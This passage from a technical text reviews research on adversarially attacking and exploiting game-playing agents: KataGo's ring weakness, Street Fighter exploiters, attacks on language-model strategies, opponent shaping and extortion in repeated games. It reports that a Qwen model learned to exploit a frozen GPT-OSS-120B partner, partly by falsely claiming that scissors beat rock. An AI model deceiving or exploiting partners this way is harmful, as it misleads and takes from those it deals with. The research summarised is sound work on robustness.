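The ninth adversary won about ten times as often as the fresh adversary had at 4,096 visits, even though KataGo was using sixteen times as much search. A researcher who had trained only the fresh adversary might have concluded that 4,096 visits were enough to protect KataGo. The ninth adversary also beat the versions that the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight had trained on, even at high search budgets. Those versions had looked safer than the rest because the earlier adversaries did rather poorly against them, but Tseng and colleagues conclude that those adversaries had got stuck.

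The successful rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. These differences are minor to a human player, and someone who has learned to defend one ring can defend the others. KataGo didn't generalise in this way, so training on one kind of ring left it vulnerable to other kinds. The maximin policy for Go stayed the same throughout, but after each repair the adversary could find more positions where KataGo had little training data and made large errors.

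Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. The main obstacle is the computing needed to find them, which in the nine rounds was 18 times what the repairs took. Designers could look for ways to generate varied attacks with less computing, or for training methods that generalise from fewer examples. Neither approach has yet produced a Go program that withstands new adversaries in tests like these.

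The latest network tested in these experiments dates from May 2024. KataGo's news page lists a new version in April 2025 that changes the training data it records, as well as further networks from outside developers. The win rates in the table therefore describe past versions, and later ones may be easier or harder to beat.

### Exploiters in Street Fighter

Another possible remedy is to train agents against a population of opponents. *FightLadder* (2024) tested this in the fighting game Street Fighter II, and Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reprints the experiment. The researchers started with an agent trained against the game's built-in opponent. They trained it further with five two-player methods, then froze the highest-rated agent from each. They used a standard learning algorithm to train an exploiter against each frozen agent until the exploiter's results stopped improving,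 and repeated this with three random seeds.

In the table, the first number in each pair is for agents on the left of the screen and the second for agents on the right. The rating is an Elo score, which rises when an agent beats others in the comparison.

| Training method | Rating of best agent | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in character only | not rated | 99%, 99% |
| Two agents learning independently | 1,082, 1,164 | 96%, 91% |
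| Past opponents, all equally often | 1,079, 1,150 | 100%, 95% |
| Past opponents, in equilibrium proportions | 1,262, 1,517 | 97%, 88% |
| League with specialised exploiters | 1,682, 1,503 | 94%, 94% |

In league training, some agents in the population train only to find weaknesses in others. The league's best left-side agent was rated 600 points above the best independent learner, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games. But newly trained exploiters' win rates against these two agents differed by only two percentage points, less than the variation between seeds. An agent can get much better at beating the other agents in a comparison and remain almost as easy to exploit.

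People could exploit the agents too, for example by staying in a defensive posture and using well-timed low kicks. But these agents were far less skilled at their game than KataGo is at Go. The built-in character was rated higher than every agent in the comparison except the league's best left-side one. A general lack of skill may therefore explain more of these agents' losses than of KataGo's, and longer training might have helped.

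Training a full exploiter for every agent takes a lot of compute. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026), which studies how agents in the same game can learn how long to hold each action, proposes a test that would take less. Researchers would train exploiters that have to hold each action for what seems like too long. If such a clumsy opponent wins, the agent has an obvious weakness. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs no training because it searches directly for game settings in which the agent performs badly.

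### Language-model strategies under attack

*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the frozen-agent test to strategies written in plain English. A language model wrote a strategy for each role in 13 games and negotiations, and a single model then carried out all the strategies, so that differences in the results came from the strategies. To test a strategy, Shen and colleagues froze it and let an attacking model revise its counter-strategy over ten rounds of four matches each. The strategy's robustness score was its lowest result in any round.

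The paper's own method has the model write a strategy for every player. In each round, the model then updates all the players' strategies at once, responding to a summary of the other players' past strategies in each case. A variant responds only to the latest strategies, like the guard who retrained on last week's log. The table compares both with other ways of using the same model, including asking it to reason about the opponent's beliefs.

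| How the model produced the strategy | Average result in a tournament | Worst result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0.500 | 0.355 |
| Reviewing its own work | 0.477 | 0.348 |
| Debate | 0.496 | 0.363 |
| Reasoning about the opponent's beliefs | 0.527 | 0.369 |
| Responding to the latest strategies | 0.491 | 0.374 |
| Responding to all past strategies | 0.533 | 0.421 |

Responding to all past strategies gave the best average on both measures. Responding only to the latest strategies gave the second-best average robustness score, but entirely because of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, its strategies quickly settled on constant defection and scored 0.469 under attack, while the other methods in the table scored 0.125 or less. Without the prisoner's dilemma, its average robustness score falls to 0.366, the lowest in the table, and responding to all past strategies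 still leads with 0.446. Constant defection is hard to exploit, but it gives up the gains from cooperating with a partner such as tit-for-tat.

For most methods, the worst result came in rounds two to four, and later attacks often did less damage. Shen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting by the attacker and conclude that ten rounds are usually enough to estimate exploitability. But the fresh Go adversary stalled against a program that another adversary could beat, so a better attacker might also have found weaknesses in these strategies.

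The scores can also be too low. If each round's result comes only from its four matches, bad luck will make some rounds look worse than they are. A strategy with an even chance of winning each match would score only about 0.14, on average, in the worst of ten rounds. The comparison between methods is therefore more reliable than the scores, which aren't strict bounds on exploitability.

### People and language models against adaptive bots

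A player with a fixed policy can still adapt during a game by responding to earlier moves. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) compared how people and language models played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs, or bots. Some bots followed fixed patterns, while the adaptive ones tracked regularities in the player's moves, predicted the next move and played whatever would beat it. The human data came from an earlier experiment with 411 participants, and each language model played 20 games against each bot.

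Anyone can win a third of the rounds on average by playing at random, whatever the opponent does. People won less often than that against the two hardest adaptive bots, as did GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which means the bots exploited both. The same bots didn't exploit Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5.1, which won slightly more than a third of the rounds.

Playing against these bots is a less demanding test than facing a newly trained opponent, because researchers wrote the bots' rules in advance and no bot had practised against a particular model. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues also searched for short programs that predict each player's moves, and their results suggest that a more specialised opponent might do better. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash typically gave the model's actual move a probability of about 49%, compared with 33% for a random guess. Some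 of this predictability probably comes from games against patterned bots, where repeating a winning response is sensible, but an opponent with a similar program could exploit the rest.

The fitted programs also suggest why some models did better than people. The program for people tracks how often the opponent has used each move. The programs for the two Gemini models also use the opponent's previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 uses still more detail. None of them accounts for an opponent who is also modelling the player. These programs are only hypotheses about how the players choose, but if they are roughly right, an opponent who thinks one step further might be able to exploit even the stronger models.

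### Access to the agent and the choice of game

The Go adversaries had advantages that many real opponents lack. They could run KataGo's network on any position and play as many games against it as their trainers' budget allowed, while KataGo stayed the same. An attacker can do this with software that anyone can download or with a product the attacker can buy. It is much harder with a private program that its owner updates often.

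People have since reproduced the ring attack without these advantages. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, studied records of the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have used the attack against several more programs, including FineArt, a closed-source program from the Chinese company Tencent. People adapted the attack to new targets better than the adversary did, which won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it hadn't trained on.

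The attackers relied on access to KataGo to find the weakness, but other people could then exploit it without that access. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it in this way before. Keeping a program private makes its weaknesses harder to search for, but doesn't protect it from an attack discovered on a similar public program.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, because a single blunder can decide a long game and there are far too many positions for any program to practise them all. Tseng and colleagues argue that in other respects Go favours the defender. The programs are far better than any human, and an attacker can make only legal moves. Because the game is zero-sum, ordinary training already includes an opponent trying to win, and a program needn't sacrifice average performance to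 become robust. The defenders also knew which attack to expect, and that attack is simple enough to explain to a novice.

These advantages make the defences' failure more significant, but other training methods might still work. KataGo learns by self-play, which doesn't guarantee an equilibrium in practice. Methods that aim at equilibrium more directly have beaten professional poker players and scaled to Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a much larger game tree than Go. Both teams recommend trying such methods, but neither tested them on Go. The closest test here is the Street Fighter method that trains against past opponents in equilibrium proportions. Opponents trained to exploit its agents still won about nine games in ten, though those agents were weaker than the built-in character.

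## Partners who adapt

The trained opponents in Go and Street Fighter gained only when the agent lost. A partner also responds to the agent's policy, but it pursues its own interests, which may overlap with the agent's. When they do, an agent that plans for the worst response can rule out the best available outcome.

### Committing to the stag

In the stag hunt, each hunter gets 4 if they hunt the stag together and 3 for hunting the hare. Suppose hunting the stag alone now gives 0 instead of 1. The hare is still the maximin choice. But if one hunter sets off after the stag and his partner sees this before she chooses, she joins him, because that gives her 4 rather than the 3 she would get from the hare. Both hunters then get 4. As in the inspection game, the maximin calculation excludes this outcome because it allows for a partner who would give up 1 of her own payoff to reduce his by 4.

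By choosing first, he earns his Stackelberg value, also called the commitment value. For player $i$ it is

$$V_i^{\mathrm{S}}=\max_{\pi_i}\,V_i\big(\pi_i,\mathrm{BR}(\pi_i)\big).$$

A co-player with several best responses is usually assumed to pick the one that the first player prefers. The maximin value is calculated using the response most harmful to the first player instead of a best response, so it can't be higher than the commitment value. The two values are equal in two-player zero-sum games, but in the stag hunt the maximin value is 3 and the commitment value is 4, and for the principal in the inspection game they are −5 and 2.5.

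A commitment works only if the partner believes it. If she thinks he will hunt the stag with probability $b$, she expects $4b$ from joining him, so she joins only if $b$ is above three quarters. He needs the same confidence in her, because he earns nothing if she doesn't respond. If she can't see his choice but can learn it from repeated hunts, he has to accept some losses first. If she hunts hares for the first $k$ days and joins him after that, he earns $4(T-k)$ over $T$ days, compared with $3T$ from hunting hares, so committing earns him more once $T$ exceeds $4k$. If she takes five days to learn, that happens after 20 days.

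A player who faces two or more learners may get less than the commitment value. *Playing against no-regret players* proves that if the learners have low external regret, the player can still secure a weaker version of this value, in which the learners respond with a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a shared signal may coordinate the learners' choices.

### Training with varied partners

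An agent may also have to work with a stranger who has fixed habits and no time to learn new ones. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination. Agents that train only with copies of themselves tend to do badly at it, because they come to rely on conventions that strangers don't know.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob either guesses the number, scoring 1 if right and −1 if wrong, or passes and scores 0. He then learns the number. An Alice and Bob who train together agree on a code, but a different Alice may use any of the 23 other codes. If Bob doesn't know the code and never adapts, he should always pass, because a random guess loses half a point on average. He would earn about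 12 points by passing the first time he sees each signal and using the answer to guess correctly when it recurs.

The usual remedy is to train an agent with a varied population of partners. In fictitious co-play, a method from 2021, designers train several pairs of agents from different random starts. They save copies from the beginning, middle and end of training, so the pool includes partners of different skill. A new agent learns to do well on average with the whole pool. This is domain randomisation with partners in place of environments. An agent with memory could learn to recognise its partner and adjust.

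Ni and colleagues argue that such agents often settle instead on one compromise policy that works tolerably with everyone. In the signalling game, this policy fell further behind as the pool of training partners grew. Their method groups the training partners by how well they work with one another's usual partners, and trains a specialist for each group. During play, it predicts what the new partner is trying to do and picks the matching specialist.

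The tests used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. The method matched or beat a single generalist in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. In the hardest kitchen, both methods improved as the pool grew from 5 partners to 75, but the specialists improved more. This is good evidence for identifying partners explicitly, though the test partners were trained in much the same way as the practice partners.

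### Agents that don't learn from the history of play

A more general approach is to have a neural network choose its actions based on the record of play so far. This is in-context learning, in which the network's behaviour changes within an encounter while its weights stay fixed. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a version of Overcooked with a restricted view and changing recipes.

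One study compared two methods that work well for single agents. Algorithm Distillation trains a network to imitate records of another program's gradual improvement, in the hope that the network will learn how to improve. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict an expert's action from a sample of earlier play. Both were trained on about 150 million steps of play with 80 partners, all produced by reinforcement learning. The test partners followed hand-written rules. Some contributed almost nothing on their own, while others could do most of the work alone.

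| Average score | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

The averages for familiar kitchens slightly understate how well both methods did. In five of the six kitchens, both did at least as well as the random baseline, but in the sixth they scored well below zero, apparently because they got in their partners' way.

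More importantly, neither method improved with experience. Each agent played 100 episodes with the same partner, and on average its last 20 went little better than its first 20. Jing and colleagues tried longer histories, larger networks, a different kind of memory and direct information about the partner's actions, but scores still didn't rise steadily during play. The agents had not learned to compensate for a partner who did little. In four of the familiar kitchens, both methods scored 0 with the two least capable families of partner and 40 with the most capable one.

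The shift from trained to hand-written partners explains only part of this. The agents scored somewhat better with unfamiliar partners trained with reinforcement learning, but still improved little during play. However, both methods learn from recorded games, and training through direct play may work better.

### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, did train agents through direct play, in a much simpler game, a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

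Each learning agent spent half its games with another learner and half with simple partners drawn at random. Each simple partner had five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learners had to infer from a partner's moves which kind it was.

Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms. One was a standard method called advantage actor-critic. In the other, a network $p$ learns to predict how games continue, including the agent's own moves, and the agent then favours actions that lead to good predicted results:

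$$\pi(a\mid h)\;\propto\;p(a\mid h)\,e^{\beta \hat Q(h,a)}.$$

Here $h$ is the history of the game, $\hat Q$ is the average payoff in simulated continuations, and $\beta$ sets how strongly payoffs matter. The network retrains on all the games so far, like the guard who used every past log. The learners ended up cooperating with each other under both algorithms.

To explain this result, Weis and colleagues reproduced it in stages:

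1. They trained an agent with simple partners only. It learned to identify a partner's rule during the game and to move towards the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by rewarding cooperation just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share of the gains.
3. They paired two agents that had learned extortion and let both continue to learn. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then, as their weights changed, from one game to the next.

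Suppose an extortionist cooperates with probability 3/4 after the partner cooperates and always defects after the partner defects. A partner who always cooperates then gets 0.5 a round on average, while one who always defects gets close to 0. The partner's best response is to cooperate, which gives the extortionist 1.25. Cooperating remains the best response for any probability above one half, so the extortionist's commitment value is 1.5, compared with 1 from mutual cooperation and a maximin value of 0. Unlike the hunter's commitment, which benefited both sides, commitment here can give one player nearly all the gains.

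If two players both follow this rule and start by cooperating, cooperation soon dies out, and each earns an expected total of only 4 over the 100 rounds. Either player can raise their own total to 6 by returning every cooperative move, and if both do so, each earns 100. Learning can therefore lead two extortionists to cooperate.

In the experiment, the extorting agent earned about 0.9 a round with the predictive algorithm and about 1.25 with actor-critic. Because 0.9 is slightly less than the payoff for mutual cooperation, the agent using the predictive algorithm gained a larger share of a smaller total. The last stage was also less reliable with actor-critic, as its agents moved towards cooperation at first but returned to defection in some runs.

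Two changes to the full training stopped cooperation from emerging. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple partners, the learners ended up defecting because they had no need to learn to adapt. The learners also defected when they were told at the start what kind of partner they had. An agent with this information can keep a separate policy for other learners, and that policy doesn't have to respond to anything they do. Other learners then can't extort the agent, so extortion creates no pressure to cooperate.

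### Shaping a language model as it learns

An agent can also influence how a partner's weights change between games, which researchers call opponent shaping. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The ordinary learner updated its weights after every 20-round episode and treated the other player as part of the environment. The shaper updated only after five episodes and saw a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn which behaviour changed the learner in ways that benefited the shaper.

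The table shows average payoffs per round after training, alongside the theoretical values. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In the stag hunt, a player who hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare. In chicken, going straight is profitable only if the other player swerves.

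| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's commitment value | Learner facing the shaper | Learner's maximin value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 3.67 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 3 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 4 | 3.96 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 6 | 2.86 | 1 |

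In the last three games, the shaper got about its commitment value, which is what it could have got by committing to a policy against a partner who best-responds. Both players benefited in the stag hunt, where nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners had ended up hunting hares. In the standard prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, the shaper got more than its commitment value. The learner got less than it could have secured by always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma or choosing at random in matching pennies.

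These two results reflect the learner's weakness as much as the shaper's skill. In matching pennies, a learner with low external regret would have held the shaper to an average payoff of about 0 in the long run. Garcia Segura and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value in this game, because at the usual rate the learners settled on predictable play. A slower learner has more trouble changing its play once the shaper has found a pattern in it.

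The extra information alone doesn't explain the shaper's success. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a count of outcomes within each episode, its results in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies hardly changed. The learner seemed to gain an advantage in chicken, but the advantage reversed when the researchers changed the other player's action labels, which also changed that player's initial habits.

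Whether shaping leads to cooperation depends on the shaper's reward. With ordinary payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cooperated often, then only as much as it needed to keep the learner cooperating, and finally exploited the learner almost completely. It cooperated reliably only after Garcia Segura and colleagues raised its reward for cooperating.

Low swap regret would give a learner more protection, since Deng and colleagues showed that it holds the other player to the commitment value in the long run. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* proves a converse, that against any learning algorithm without low swap regret, the other player can gain substantially more than the commitment value in some game. The game in the proof is very large, with 1,024 actions for the other player if the learner has ten, so the result doesn't mean that every such learner is easy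 to exploit in practice.

Even low swap regret may take many rounds to protect the learner. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a family of games in which the commitment value is 0 but the other player can get $r/\varepsilon$ a round while the learner's regret is only $r$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a regret of 0.005 a round lets the other player get 0.5. The paper also notes that games with private information or several moves require stronger conditions. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has several moves if the learner chooses a policy for the whole episode.

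### Cooperation that a learner can't exploit

Instead of learning during deployment, an agent can follow a fixed policy that gives its partners a reason to cooperate. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tried to train such policies in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent maximises its own reward, made models from several families greedy in all three of their games. The models had started out fairly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma.

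In Trust-and-Split, the most complex game, two players divide ten coins each round. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then claim coins, which are split in proportion to their claims if those total more than ten. Each player averages 50 a round if they always let the player with the winning hand take everything, and 27.5 if both always claim everything.

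Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, which they ran with low reasoning effort. Qwen learned to exploit the larger model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins.

Their remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes how strongly training reinforces each action. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the policy's average result from the same situation. Ordinary training weights the agent's action at time $t$ by its own advantage $A^1_t$, while Advantage Alignment uses

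$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage. If the agent has recently done well, the extra term favours actions that also help the partner. If it has done badly, the term favours actions that hurt the partner. Training therefore needs access to the partner's rewards, but the finished policy doesn't.

| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First player | Second player |
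|---|---|---|
| Two unconditional cooperators | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The new agents got most of the gains from cooperation and lost little to greedy partners. Piche and colleagues then froze these agents and trained opponents against them, as they had done with GPT-OSS-120B. This time the opponents learned to cooperate. As in Go, other attackers might still succeed, and Piche and colleagues don't claim a worst-case guarantee.

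Training was less dependable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a different model, Olmo 3, broke down. Playing against past versions of the agent helped in one of the simpler games, but every run became greedy without the extra term, so variety among past versions wasn't enough to produce cooperation here. Weis and colleagues had instead used simple partners whose rules covered the whole range of responses to the previous round.

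### Fixed policies and adaptive policies

In these experiments, GPT-OSS-120B stayed the same while another model learned what it would accept, and the ordinary Gemma learner changed in ways that the shaper exploited. The frozen agent that Weis and colleagues extorted had both weaknesses, because it adapted during each game by a rule that never changed. A co-player that anticipates such a rule can choose what the agent will adapt to.

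A fixed policy can still be safe if it responds to the partner in the right way. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the section on policy regret, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Over 100 rounds, always defecting guarantees 100 points. Tit-for-tat guarantees 99, because a constant defector exploits it only in the first round. A partner who best-responds to tit-for-tat cooperates until the last round, which gives tit-for-tat 297 points, almost 200 more than always defecting guarantees.

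Repeated stag hunts involve a similar trade-off. A hunter can go for the stag until his partner first fails to join him, and hunt hares after that. At worst, he ends up with 3 less in total than if he had hunted hares from the start. He would risk the same 3 in a single hunt, where he could gain at most 1.

### Beyond small games

These policies rely on the agent knowing whether its partner cooperated. In a prisoner's dilemma with two moves, that is obvious after every round. It is fairly easy in Trust-and-Split too, because both players see each other's hands and claims before the next round and can spot any lies. Reciprocity would be much harder if the agent never found out that it had been deceived, or mistook a clumsy partner for a selfish one.

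The results on greed and exploitation have carried over best to richer games. Ordinary training produced greedy play in small networks and in several families of language models, with and without conversation. Cooperation has carried over less completely. Advantage Alignment agents earned nearly the full cooperative payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, but only about 86% of the maximum in a game where players divide several kinds of items and 83% in Trust-and-Split. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested shaping with only one small model, which chose between two single-word actions, and they expect that free conversation could change the results substantially.

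The mechanism that Weis and colleagues describe may not arise in larger games. It requires agents that adapt during play, and the agents in Jing and colleagues' kitchens didn't. Jing and colleagues also kept the partners' policies fixed to isolate one side's adaptation. If the partners had been adapting too, the agents would have had to identify behaviour that was changing in response to their own.
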